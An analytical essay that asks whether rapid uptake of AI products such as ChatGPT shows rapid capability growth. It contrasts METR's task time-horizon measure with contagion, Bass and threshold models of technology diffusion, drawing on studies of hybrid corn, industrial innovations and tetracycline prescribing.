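# Does Rapid AI Adoption Show Rapid AI Progress? Separating Deployment Speed from Capability Growth

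## What is the difference between capability, deployment and adoption?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can advance in two senses that people often conflate: the systems get better, or more people use them. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is the usual example. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later, and people still cite the number to show how fast AI is advancing. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how many people used ChatGPT. The software's abilities barely changed during those two months, so someone who signed up in January 2023 used much the same model as someone who signed up in the first week.

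The number is still relevant to progress. People presumably came partly because the chatbot could do things that earlier chatbots could not, though it was also free and easy to use. To ask how much improvement contributed to this rapid uptake, and how recent that improvement was, we need a separate term for each step between developing AI in a laboratory and people changing how they work.

### From the laboratory to the law firm

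Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review work they like, has an example. A company creates a new large language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text), someone builds a legal research tool on the model, and law firms start using the tool.

When training ends, the model has a certain *capability*, meaning what an AI system can do when tested under stated conditions, regardless of who uses it. The definition includes the conditions because a model's score depends on the tools and computing budget that testers allow it. No law firm has used the model yet, and perhaps nobody outside the company has. It is still a *frontier model* if it is one of the most capable in existence at that date, because the term covers unreleased models. The frontier can therefore advance a long way without any new users.

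*Deployment* means making the model available to users in a product or service, here the research tool. *Adoption* is the decision by a person or firm to use it, such as when a lawyer hears about the tool, tries it on an old case and decides to keep it. The lawyer's *adoption lag* is the time between the tool's launch and that decision. *Diffusion* is the process by which adoption and serious use spread through a population, such as all the law firms in a country. The definition includes serious use because adopters differ in *intensity of use*, meaning how much they use the technology and for what. One associate may look up a citation once a month while another drafts every memorandum with the tool, yet both would answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they use AI. Eventually the firm may change what it asks of junior lawyers, how it checks their work and what it charges for it, but access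 to the tool does not automatically lead to these changes.

The review in Jotwell discusses the work of two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who base their account of AI's future on this chain. They separate invention (the scientific or engineering act of creation), innovation (turning the invention into a useful tool) and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the pair's paper, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption followed by adaptation. His examples are a large language model for invention, an AI code editor for innovation, individuals creating simple apps with AI for early adoption, and extreme personalization for adaptation.

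The pair make the last split because its two parts move at different speeds. In a guide to their argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while reforming an institution or coordinating many parties is much more uncertain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

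This is why they say that deployment is not diffusion. The guide gives a good example. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for nearly a year, and hardly anyone was using them. Then in August 2025 the company released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose automatically between kinds of model, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The models had already been built and deployed, but now users no longer had to pick them from a menu. A reader who took that summer's jump in use for a jump in capability would date the capability most of a year too late.

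Narayanan and Kapoor use the chain to argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly even if capability keeps rising fast. One can accept the chain without accepting that forecast. They apply the separation consistently. When they gained new readers because GPT-5 had disappointed people, they objected that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough was a reason to change one's mind about their view.

### Two S-curves

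Adoption and capability are easy to confuse, partly because writers on technology draw both the spread of a product and its technical improvement as S-shaped curves.

An *adoption curve* plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time. It starts shallow, steepens as the technology catches on, and flattens when few non-users remain. A *performance curve* plots a technology's measured performance against time or research effort. It can have the same shape for different reasons. Early work goes slowly, then a workable design lets engineers improve the technology quickly, and then the design nears some limit. Adoption cannot exceed 100 percent, but nobody knows in advance where the limit on performance lies or whether a new design will raise it.

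A technology's capability can grow quickly while its adoption hardly changes, or the reverse. A product can keep spreading for twenty years even if its makers stop improving it the day it launches. A laboratory can also double a model's performance in a few months while the share of lawyers who use it stays almost the same.

The level of capability also differs from *capability growth*, the rate at which the best systems' capability rises over time. Suppose two technologies can both handle one-hour tasks today, but the length of task they can handle doubles every 196 days for one and every 89 days for the other. If *H*₀ is today's level and *D* is the doubling time, the level after a time *t* is *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*). A customer who tries both products today will find them equally good, but a year from now one will handle tasks of about 3.6 hours and the other tasks of about 17 hours. A lawyer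 who decides that a research tool has become good enough is responding to its level, so the decision carries little information about *D*.

Forecasters need *D*, and they will get their dates wrong if they infer it from user numbers. Overseers have the more immediate worry that a laboratory may have a dangerous capability for months before any product contains it.

### METR's time horizon

Measuring capability growth without relying on data about users requires a scale that shows how much models improve. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, do little more than rank models. If one model scores 60 percent and its successor scores 70, the successor is probably better, but we can't tell from the scores how many times better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chose human working time as its unit. In a March 2025 paper, Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the 50 percent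 *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts.

METR explains the computation on its running page of results, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Then an AI agent, which is a model plus software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a human a time *t* is

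*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

where *a* reflects how able the model is and *b* how steeply its success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability is one half where log *t* = *a*/*b*, and that value of *t* is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than the humans did. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

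In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it redid the estimates after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, at 196 days. For models since 2023, the new estimate was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

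The figures of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months cover different periods and tasks, so together they don't establish a steady acceleration. The最 recent figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures of 131 and 89. The November result is good support for the view that growth since 2023 has been much faster than the average since 2019, but on its own it is not evidence of a further speed-up during 2026. It also doesn't show where the top of the performance curve might be. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because the lower part of an S looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

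### Limits of the measure

The horizon estimate for any single model is much less certain than the trend. Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates are this uncertain because the best models failed very few of the tasks, and METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more when models fail so few tasks. When METR (2026) fixed one modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent and earlier models'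 by less.

The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, though an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

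Human task time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January estimates were about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Models crossed the easier range in those two years, so some of the fast trend since 2023 may come from how difficulty is measured. The following year's growth is harder to explain this way. Going from one hour to Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours means that the time horizon doubled every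 three to four months, and even the bottom of that model's interval implies a doubling about every five months.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that is scored automatically. By its comparison, a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Some jobs are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and METR cannot yet measure horizons at 99 percent. METR also reports in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

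These gaps clearly affect the level, but it is less clear whether they affect the growth rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though from different starting points. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI to argue that horizons on the company's real work, at 80 percent success, are about 33 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's measure imply, and that they grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. The factor of 33 is somewhat uncertain because Naam compares the company's data with estimates derived from a separate index of benchmarks.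 It is easier to believe that horizons on real work are shorter, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's offices and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

METR's November update added work of this less checkable kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the ratings rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. That is an improvement, but two grades from human judges are far from enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

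## What determines how fast a technology spreads?

METR can measure capability without data on users, but to infer capability from user numbers, we need to know why people adopt a technology when they do. Sociologists and economists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with data on farmers and factories, and they have two main explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In a *contagion model*, adoption spreads because users influence or inform non-users. In a *threshold model*, each user adopts once the technology's net value (its benefits minus its costs) passes that user's threshold.

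### Contagion

Suppose everyone would want a new technology if they knew how good it was, and they find out by talking to someone who has it. Let *F* be the share of people who have adopted. If people meet at random, the number of meetings between a user and a non-user is proportional to *F*(1 − *F*), and some fraction of those meetings produces a new user. So

d*F*/d*t* = *bF*(1 − *F*)

where *b* combines how often people meet and how often a meeting persuades someone. To solve this, divide both sides by *F*(1 − *F*). Since 1/[*F*(1 − *F*)] equals 1/*F* + 1/(1 − *F*), integrating gives

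ln[*F*/(1 − *F*)] = *a* + *bt*, or *F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

where *a* depends on how many people had adopted at the start. This is the logistic curve, the same function that METR fits to success rates, now with time along the bottom. Growth is slow at first because few users can spread the word, fastest when half the population has adopted, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. If *b* is 1 per year, adoption goes from 12 to 88 percent in four years. If *b* is 0.5, it takes eight.

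The equation has an awkward feature, which is that if nobody has adopted yet, nobody ever will. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, added a second route to adoption in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *p* + *qF* is the chance per year that someone who has not yet adopted does so. The guide *The Bass Model* calls *p* the coefficient of innovation, or external influence, because it covers people who adopt regardless of how many others have, such as after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation is *q*, and *qF* is the influence of existing users, which grows as *F* does. Bass tested the model on the sales histories of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

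Take *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. In the first year about 3.6 percent of the population adopts, roughly four-fifths of them through *p* and the rest through *q*. To find the peak, multiply out the right-hand side to get *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*², which is largest when *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*, or 46 percent. Solving the equation from a start at zero gives the time at which adoption reaches that share:

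*t** = ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) = ln(12.67)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

At that point about 11 percent of the population is adopting per year, and by year ten 81 percent have the product.

These values are realistic, though *p* is on the high side. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average estimates from 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and from 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*. Moving *q* to the top of its range only brings the peak forward to 5.1 years, but moving *p* to the bottom of its range delays it to 16.5 years. Hall's survey of the field, *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), reports that word of mouth plays a much bigger part than the media in the spread of consumer durables. The figures are consistent with that, but the media can still have a large effect on when the spread gets going. If a launch made so many headlines that *p* tripled to 0.09, adoption of the same product would peak after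 about three years.

A better product probably gets more press and more recommendations, so *p* does not reflect publicity alone. The two numbers are also not fixed properties of a product. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) compared 213 applications and related the estimates to the country and the estimation procedure as well as to the type of innovation.

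### Thresholds

The economist Paul David thought that many people who haven't adopted a technology might be making the right choice, whereas the contagion story treats them as missing out. He set out this alternative in a 1969 paper that became well known even though it went unpublished for a long time, according to Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*. Stephen Davies developed the approach further in a 1979 book on industrial processes.

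David's original case was the mechanical reaper, which saved harvest labor on nineteenth-century American grain farms. A reaper cost the same whether a farmer cut twenty acres with it or two hundred, so at given wages and prices it was worth buying only above a certain acreage. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, explains that before smaller farms would adopt the reaper, it had to become cheaper relative to wages, and its 1834 design needed an improvement that its inventor patented in 1845. Hearing about the machine was not enough. As the break-even acreage fell, the reaper became worth buying on smaller and smaller farms, so the adoption curve followed the distribution of farm sizes.

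A hypothetical example shows how this produces an S-curve. Suppose every law firm knows about a research tool from the first day, and the tool never changes. Its yearly value per lawyer follows a bell curve across firms, with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $300. The price starts at $1,600 and falls by $100 a year. About 2 percent of firms buy at once. The first price cut raises the share to 5 percent, the sixth raises it from 37 to 50 percent, and the twelfth from 95 to 98 percent. The cuts are equal, but the number of firms that value the tool at close to its current price is small at first, then large, then small again.

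In this process, nobody new adopts if the price, the tool and the firms all stay the same, whereas contagion can spread an unchanged product to the whole population. Improvements in the technology can move the threshold, but so can a fall in price or a rise in wages. Rising farm wages, for example, did much to spread the tractor.

Improvement can also delay adoption. David and Olsen worked out when a firm should buy a long-lived machine whose price is falling. A firm that waits loses the profit the machine would have earned, but it saves the interest on the purchase and gets a lower price. It should therefore buy only once the yearly profit from the machine exceeds the interest plus the expected yearly fall in price. At 5 percent interest, a $100,000 machine must earn more than $5,000 a year to justify buying it now if the price is steady, and more than $25,000 if buyers expect the price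 of an equally good machine to drop by $20,000 over the next year. Fast progress is therefore a reason to wait when adoption requires a large payment that the buyer can't recover.

### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, brought economists into this field by studying why American farmers had switched to hybrid corn so much earlier and faster in some places than in others. As Stokey (2021) summarizes in *Technology diffusion*, Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 132 districts across 31 states. Each curve had three parameters. The *origin* was the year in which hybrids reached 10 percent of the acreage, the *slope* was the *b* of the equation above, and the *ceiling* was the share at which adoption levelled off. The curves explained over 90 percent of the variation in every district. Griliches then looked for economic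 differences that could account for the parameters.

The origins ranged from 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois to 1949 in parts of Alabama. Much of this lag was a delay in supply, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Good hybrids for the South only appeared in the mid-1940s, since seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed and southern research stations had produced little.

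The slope depended more on the farmers. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a shorter account of his own work, put the yield advantage of hybrids at 15 to 20 percent nearly everywhere. A 20 percent gain adds ten bushels to an acre that yielded fifty, but only four to an acre that yielded twenty. Where yields were high and farms planted a lot of corn, farmers had more to gain, and they switched faster. Griliches explained that people respond more quickly to a bigger incentive and need fewer trials to notice a bigger difference. The number of trials mattered because farmers doubted the new seed, and almost all of them tried it on only part of their land first.

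Profit also explained much of the variation in ceilings. Most of the Corn Belt reached nearly 100 percent, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota stopped at 30 to 60 percent because hybrids there were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Griliches had written in 1957 that sociological differences tend to cancel out in the long run and between regions, leaving economic differences to determine the pattern. Rural sociologists objected that he had neglected how farmers talk to one another and what they believe. According to David, Griliches replied that these factors affect both how profitable the seed is and how profitable farmers think it is, so setting them against profit was a "false dichotomy". I find Hall's view reasonable that both kinds of factor probably mattered and that the economic ones explained the differences between states pretty well.

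Sutch (2008) raises a more damaging objection in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, arguing that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in Iowa as late as 1936. Hybrids did yield more, beating the old varieties by at least 1 percent in 164 of 166 comparisons from the state's field trials between 1926 and 1940. But farmers who planted them could no longer save their own seed, and they needed fertilizer and machinery to get the full benefit. Sutch attributes the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one hybrid survived dry weather well, and later varieties were better still.

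This is a good challenge to Griliches's account of how the switch began. It weakens his comparison between regions less, because a national campaign doesn't readily explain why districts with higher yields switched faster once they had started. It also suggests that the advantage of hybrids was growing while adoption spread. When researchers planted 41 hybrids released from 1934 onward side by side in 1989 and 1990, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of release. Over a four-year switch, that comes to almost five bushels, compared with an initial gain of six to eight on a forty-bushel acre. The comparison is rough, since the trials took place decades later, but the improvement was not negligible. In the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven only by the passage of time, and that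 he had tried another model in his thesis, driven by rising quality and falling prices.

### Twelve industrial innovations

Edwin Mansfield applied the same approach to industry in 1961. He also supplied the word-of-mouth reasoning behind the logistic curve, which Griliches had used mainly because it fit the data. Mansfield tracked how twelve innovations spread among the larger firms in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. All but one required heavy new equipment. Stokey reports that the time it took for half the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

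Mansfield estimated a slope for each of the twelve innovations, then regressed the slopes on two quantities. The first was profitability, measured as the payback time that firms in the industry normally required divided by the payback time they got from the innovation. The second was the size of the initial investment relative to the firm's assets. Larger investments slowed adoption. An increase of 1 in the profitability ratio added 0.53 to the slope. For an innovation with a slope of 0.53, that increase would halve the time between 10 and 90 percent adoption, from 8.3 years to 4.1.

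The correlation was 0.997, but I wouldn't rely much on that figure. Mansfield fitted six numbers (a constant for each industry and two coefficients) to twelve data points, and one outlier, tin cans, noticeably affected the estimates. All twelve innovations also eventually reached every firm, so the sample contains no failures. The direction of the two effects is more believable than their exact size, particularly since it stayed the same without the outlier and agrees with the corn study.

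### A level, not a rate

In both studies, a technology spreads faster when it has a larger advantage over the one it replaces. The size of that advantage at a given time doesn't show how quickly the technology is improving. By Griliches's reasoning, a seed that yields 20 percent more should catch on equally fast whether breeders took two years or twenty to produce it, and whether or not they have a better one coming next year. If the same is true of AI, a rush of new users is evidence that the product is much better or much cheaper than what they had before, but only weak evidence about how fast the best systems are improving.

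Neither set of regressions included a measure of how fast the technology was improving, so the studies can't show that improvement was irrelevant. It presumably helped by making the advantage larger. David also makes a more basic objection, that the slope may not measure profitability at all. If thresholds rather than word of mouth drive adoption, the slope reflects how fast the threshold is falling and how much users differ from one another. The slope then depends partly on how fast net value changes, but capability is only one of the factors behind that change. David adds that pooling the corn data for all the states would produce a more drawn-out curve than most of the states had individually. A reader using Griliches's method would conclude that hybrids were less profitable, although nothing had changed on any farm.

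### What a chatbot avoids

Hall's survey covers many other influences on how fast a technology spreads. Most of those that delayed earlier technologies hardly affect a chatbot that people use in a web browser.

Price and existing infrastructure are the obvious factors. The firms Mansfield studied had to buy heavy machinery. Household internet access needed no new network, but its spread still depended on what telephone companies charged. It spread faster in the United States, where local calls came at a flat monthly rate, than in countries that charged for local calls by use. People could use a chatbot launched in 2022 on phones, computers and connections they had already paid for, and its maker could offer it free. The company also didn't need to develop a separate version for each district, as breeders of hybrid corn did, so the fourteen-year gap between Iowa and Alabama has no close equivalent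 for a service that can open in many countries on the same day.

A chatbot is also quick to try. A corn farmer got one result a year and had to risk part of a crop to get it, while a chatbot user can ask ten questions in a morning. If people adopt a technology once they have seen enough trials to convince them, this difference alone could shorten the process from years to days.

Many communication products also have *network effects*, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as others adopt them, so early users get little value. A fax machine, for example, is of little use until other people have one. A chatbot doesn't need a critical mass of users, because its answers are about as useful to its only user as to its hundred-millionth. But having friends who use a chatbot also gives people less reason to adopt it than having friends on a messaging service does, though friends can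 still pass on tips.

Marketing can speed adoption further. Companies sometimes price below cost to build a customer base, and economists have shown that where network effects are strong, such competition can even make a technology spread faster than is good for society. *Default distribution*, which means putting a new product inside something people already use, is particularly effective. A company that supplies an office's word processor can add an assistant in the next update, and workers may start using it without choosing it, much as ChatGPT's users began using thinking models when GPT-5 switched them over automatically. The resulting adoption numbers depend heavily on how many people already used the word processor.

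### What remains

A law firm that wants more than an AI tool in a browser tab still needs *complementary investment*, the spending and reorganization required before a technology pays off. Hall cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of new computer systems built on networked personal computers was about ten times the cost of the hardware. Factories that adopted electric power had to change their layout and reassign tasks. The law firm has to connect the tool to its files, protect client confidentiality, train staff and decide who checks the output. I don't know of an equally well-established ratio for AI, but the subscription is unlikely to be the main expense.

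It may also be hard to tell whether the tool is any good. The sociologist Everett Rogers separated *trialability*, how easily people can test an innovation, from *observability*, how easily they can judge the results. Hybrid corn was slow to test but fairly easy to judge, since a farmer could compare the harvests from two fields. A chatbot is often quick to test but hard to judge. The lawyer gets a memo in a minute, but checking whether it missed an important case can take an afternoon. This doesn't matter for a dinner recipe or a polite email, so I expect those uses to spread much faster than ones where errors are serious and hard to spot.

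Rules can also delay adoption. Local building codes slowed the spread of plastic plumbing pipe for years, even though the pipe made construction cheaper. Professions such as law and medicine have their own rules about who may perform which tasks.

Finally, the logistic and Bass models assume that no one who adopts a technology stops using it. That is usually a fair simplification, because a firm that has paid for a machine has little reason to abandon it. Hall notes that the exceptions tend to be practices, such as diets and management fashions, that people have spent little money on and can't easily tell are working. A free chatbot is even easier to drop than a diet, so many people who rush to try one may not keep using it.

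## Can an adoption curve show how fast a technology is improving?

The steepness of an adoption curve can't show how fast a technology is improving, even if everyone who adopts it keeps it and we know exactly when each person started. In the threshold model, people adopt a technology once it becomes worth having, so faster improvement can produce a steeper S-curve. But other causes can produce the same curve, and nobody can tell from the data alone which was at work. Economists call this an *identification problem*. A larger sample would reduce noise but wouldn't solve it.

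### One curve, four histories

Let a technology's capability grow at a steady rate *g*, meaning that its natural logarithm rises by *g* each year, and let the logarithm of its cost fall by *f* each year. If people care about how much capability they get per dollar, the logarithm of that ratio is

*v*(*t*) = *v*₀ + (*g* + *f*)*t*

where *v*₀ is its value at the start. Each person adopts once *v* passes their own threshold. Assume that thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, with midpoint *m* and spread *s*. The share of people whose thresholds lie below *v* is then 1 / (1 + e^−(*v* − *m*)/*s*). Substituting the expression for *v*(*t*) gives

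*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)), with *b* = (*g* + *f*)/*s*

where *a* = (*v*₀ − *m*)/*s* fixes how early the curve starts. This is the same logistic curve that the contagion model produces. Anyone who fits it to adoption data learns *b*, but *b* is a single number and it depends on three unknowns.

If *b* = 1.2 per year, adoption reaches 10 percent when *a* + *bt* = −ln 9 and 90 percent when *a* + *bt* = ln 9, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 ln 9 / 1.2, or about 3.7 years. At least four quite different histories fit this curve.

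| History | *g* | *f* | *s* | Capability growth between 10 and 90 percent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast improvement | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 81-fold |
| Similar users | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 9-fold |
| Falling price | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 3-fold |
| Word of mouth | 0 | 0 | none needed | none |

With the same starting share, these curves are identical at every date. In the fast-improvement history, capability doubles about every seven months. In the similar-users history, it takes 14 months to double, but people's thresholds are closer together, so a smaller gain leads just as many people to adopt. (With *s* = 1, a person at the 90th percentile of thresholds wants 81 times as much capability per dollar as a person at the 10th, compared with 9 times when *s* = 0.5.) In the falling-price history, capability doubles only every 28 months while the price falls by 59 percent a year. In the word-of-mouth history,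 the product does not change between the first adopter and the last.

A forecaster who assumed the same rates of improvement for the next five years would expect capability to multiply by about 400 in the fast-improvement case, 20 in the similar-users case and 4.5 in the falling-price case.

Real cases also have at least one more unknown, which is how a technology's value to its users depends on its capability. The formula assumes that doubling measured capability doubles value, but there is no particular reason to expect this. A lawyer might find a model with double the time horizon ten times as useful, or no more useful at all. If value grows as capability raised to some power *k*, the slope becomes (*kg* + *f*)/*s*, and *k* is probably the hardest of these terms to measure.

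The result does not depend on the choice of a logistic distribution. The threshold model can fit any adoption curve that never falls to any account of how the technology's value rose over the same period. It reproduces the curve exactly if the people who adopted in each month are assigned a threshold equal to the technology's value in that month. Rejecting an account therefore requires information about the thresholds from a source other than the curve.

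The shape of an adoption curve can still count against some explanations. Radio stations usually copy one another's song choices, which produces an S-curve. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves*, an analysis of when stations began playing 534 pop singles, found that payola (secret payments for airplay) can outweigh this imitation and produce a curve that is steepest at the start. A technology that takes off without a slow start therefore probably didn't spread by word of mouth alone. But many other outside influences could also cause an early surge, which is presumably why the analysis controlled for the artist's number of hits in the past year. We can't tell from an early surge whether people adopted a technology because it was better or because it was advertised.

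### Steady change in the Bass model

Bass's 1969 model leaves out price and advertising, yet it fits the sales of many products well. This is odd, since companies change both all the time. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, offered an explanation in the form of a *Generalized Bass Model*, which multiplies the original equation by a new term:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) *x*(*t*)

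In the version that Radas (2005), in *Diffusion Models in Marketing*, sets out,

*x*(*t*) = 1 + β₁ × (growth rate of price) + β₂ × (growth rate of advertising)

where β₁ is negative, because a falling price speeds up adoption.

Suppose β₁ is −2, advertising stays constant and the price falls by 20 percent a year. Then *x* is 1.4 in every year, and the right-hand side becomes (1.4*p* + 1.4*qF*)(1 − *F*). This is an ordinary Bass equation with larger coefficients. With the earlier values of 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, adoption peaks after 4.4 years instead of 6.2. An analyst who knows nothing about the price and fits the plain Bass model will get 0.042 for *p* and 0.532 for *q*, and the fit will be perfect, with no sign that the price was falling. *Pricing Problems in Adoption of New Technologies* (Wang and Bose, 2025) explains that the model's parameters absorb such influences as long as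 they stay constant or change by a constant fraction.

Bass, Krishnan and Jain wrote their model for price and advertising, but a term for the growth rate of quality would behave the same way. If quality improved at a constant percentage rate, *p* and *q* would absorb the effect, and the adoption curve would not show it separately. This makes it hard to measure AI progress from adoption, because a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is growing at a constant percentage rate.

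Uneven change does leave one. If we integrate *x*(*t*), adoption at time *t* turns out to be whatever the basic Bass curve would have reached at time

*X*(*t*) = *t* + β₁ ln[*P*(*t*)/*P*(0)] + β₂ ln[*A*(*t*)/*A*(0)]

where *P* is the price and *A* is advertising. A steady price fall makes this clock run faster. Halving the price within a week, with β₁ still at −2, moves the clock forward by 1.4 years in that week, and nobody could miss it in weekly data. Radas shows monthly sales of a real durable product that are full of jumps caused by advertising and promotions, nothing like the smooth Bass curve. An analyst with frequent data and a record of prices can use such jumps to estimate β₁. With a few yearly totals there is much less to work with. The guide *The Bass Model* recommends estimating *p* and *q* by regression but getting the effects of marketing from managers' judgment.

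A close fit is also weak evidence that a model includes the right causes, because cumulative adoption only goes up and almost any flexible S-curve will fit it well. Wang and Bose built an alternative model in which each person's chance of adopting depends on the current price and the number of existing users. It accounts for 98 to 99.6 percent of the variation in the adoption of air conditioners, color televisions and clothes dryers. That is better than both the original Bass model, which leaves out price, and the generalized one, which uses percentage changes in price. For rooftop solar panels in California, the new model accounts for 97 percent of the variation, yet it first underestimates adoption and then overestimates it.

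### Doctors and tetracycline

Researchers have run into this problem with real data. In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their 1966 book *Medical Innovation* became a standard source for the view that innovations spread by social contagion, and for decades other sociologists used its data to compare theories of how doctors influence one another.

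Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, doubted that these doctors had needed much influencing to prescribe tetracycline. It was closely related to antibiotics they already used, cost patients the same and had fewer side effects, and a doctor could soon see whether it worked. Lederle, which launched it in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every US physician in the first year. When the original researchers asked doctors what had first influenced them, 57 percent credited a company salesman and 7 percent a colleague.

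To test the idea, Van den Bulte and Lilien followed 121 of the doctors month by month and estimated the chance that one who hadn't yet prescribed the drug would start. They accounted for each doctor's professional age, journal reading and attitude to science, and used four measures of how many relevant colleagues had already adopted. Contagion from colleagues was statistically significant with all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the most exposure to adopters as for one with none. Then they added advertising, measured by pages in three medical magazines. They assumed that the effect of old advertisements faded by a quarter each month. With advertising included, contagion was no longer significant with any of the four measures. A model with advertising and no contagion fit about as well as the models with both.

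The earlier result was possible because, as the months passed, each doctor had seen more of Lederle's advertising and had more colleagues who prescribed tetracycline. The correlation between the advertising and the measures of exposure to prescribing colleagues was between 0.68 and 0.80, so researchers who left advertising out attributed its effect to contagion.

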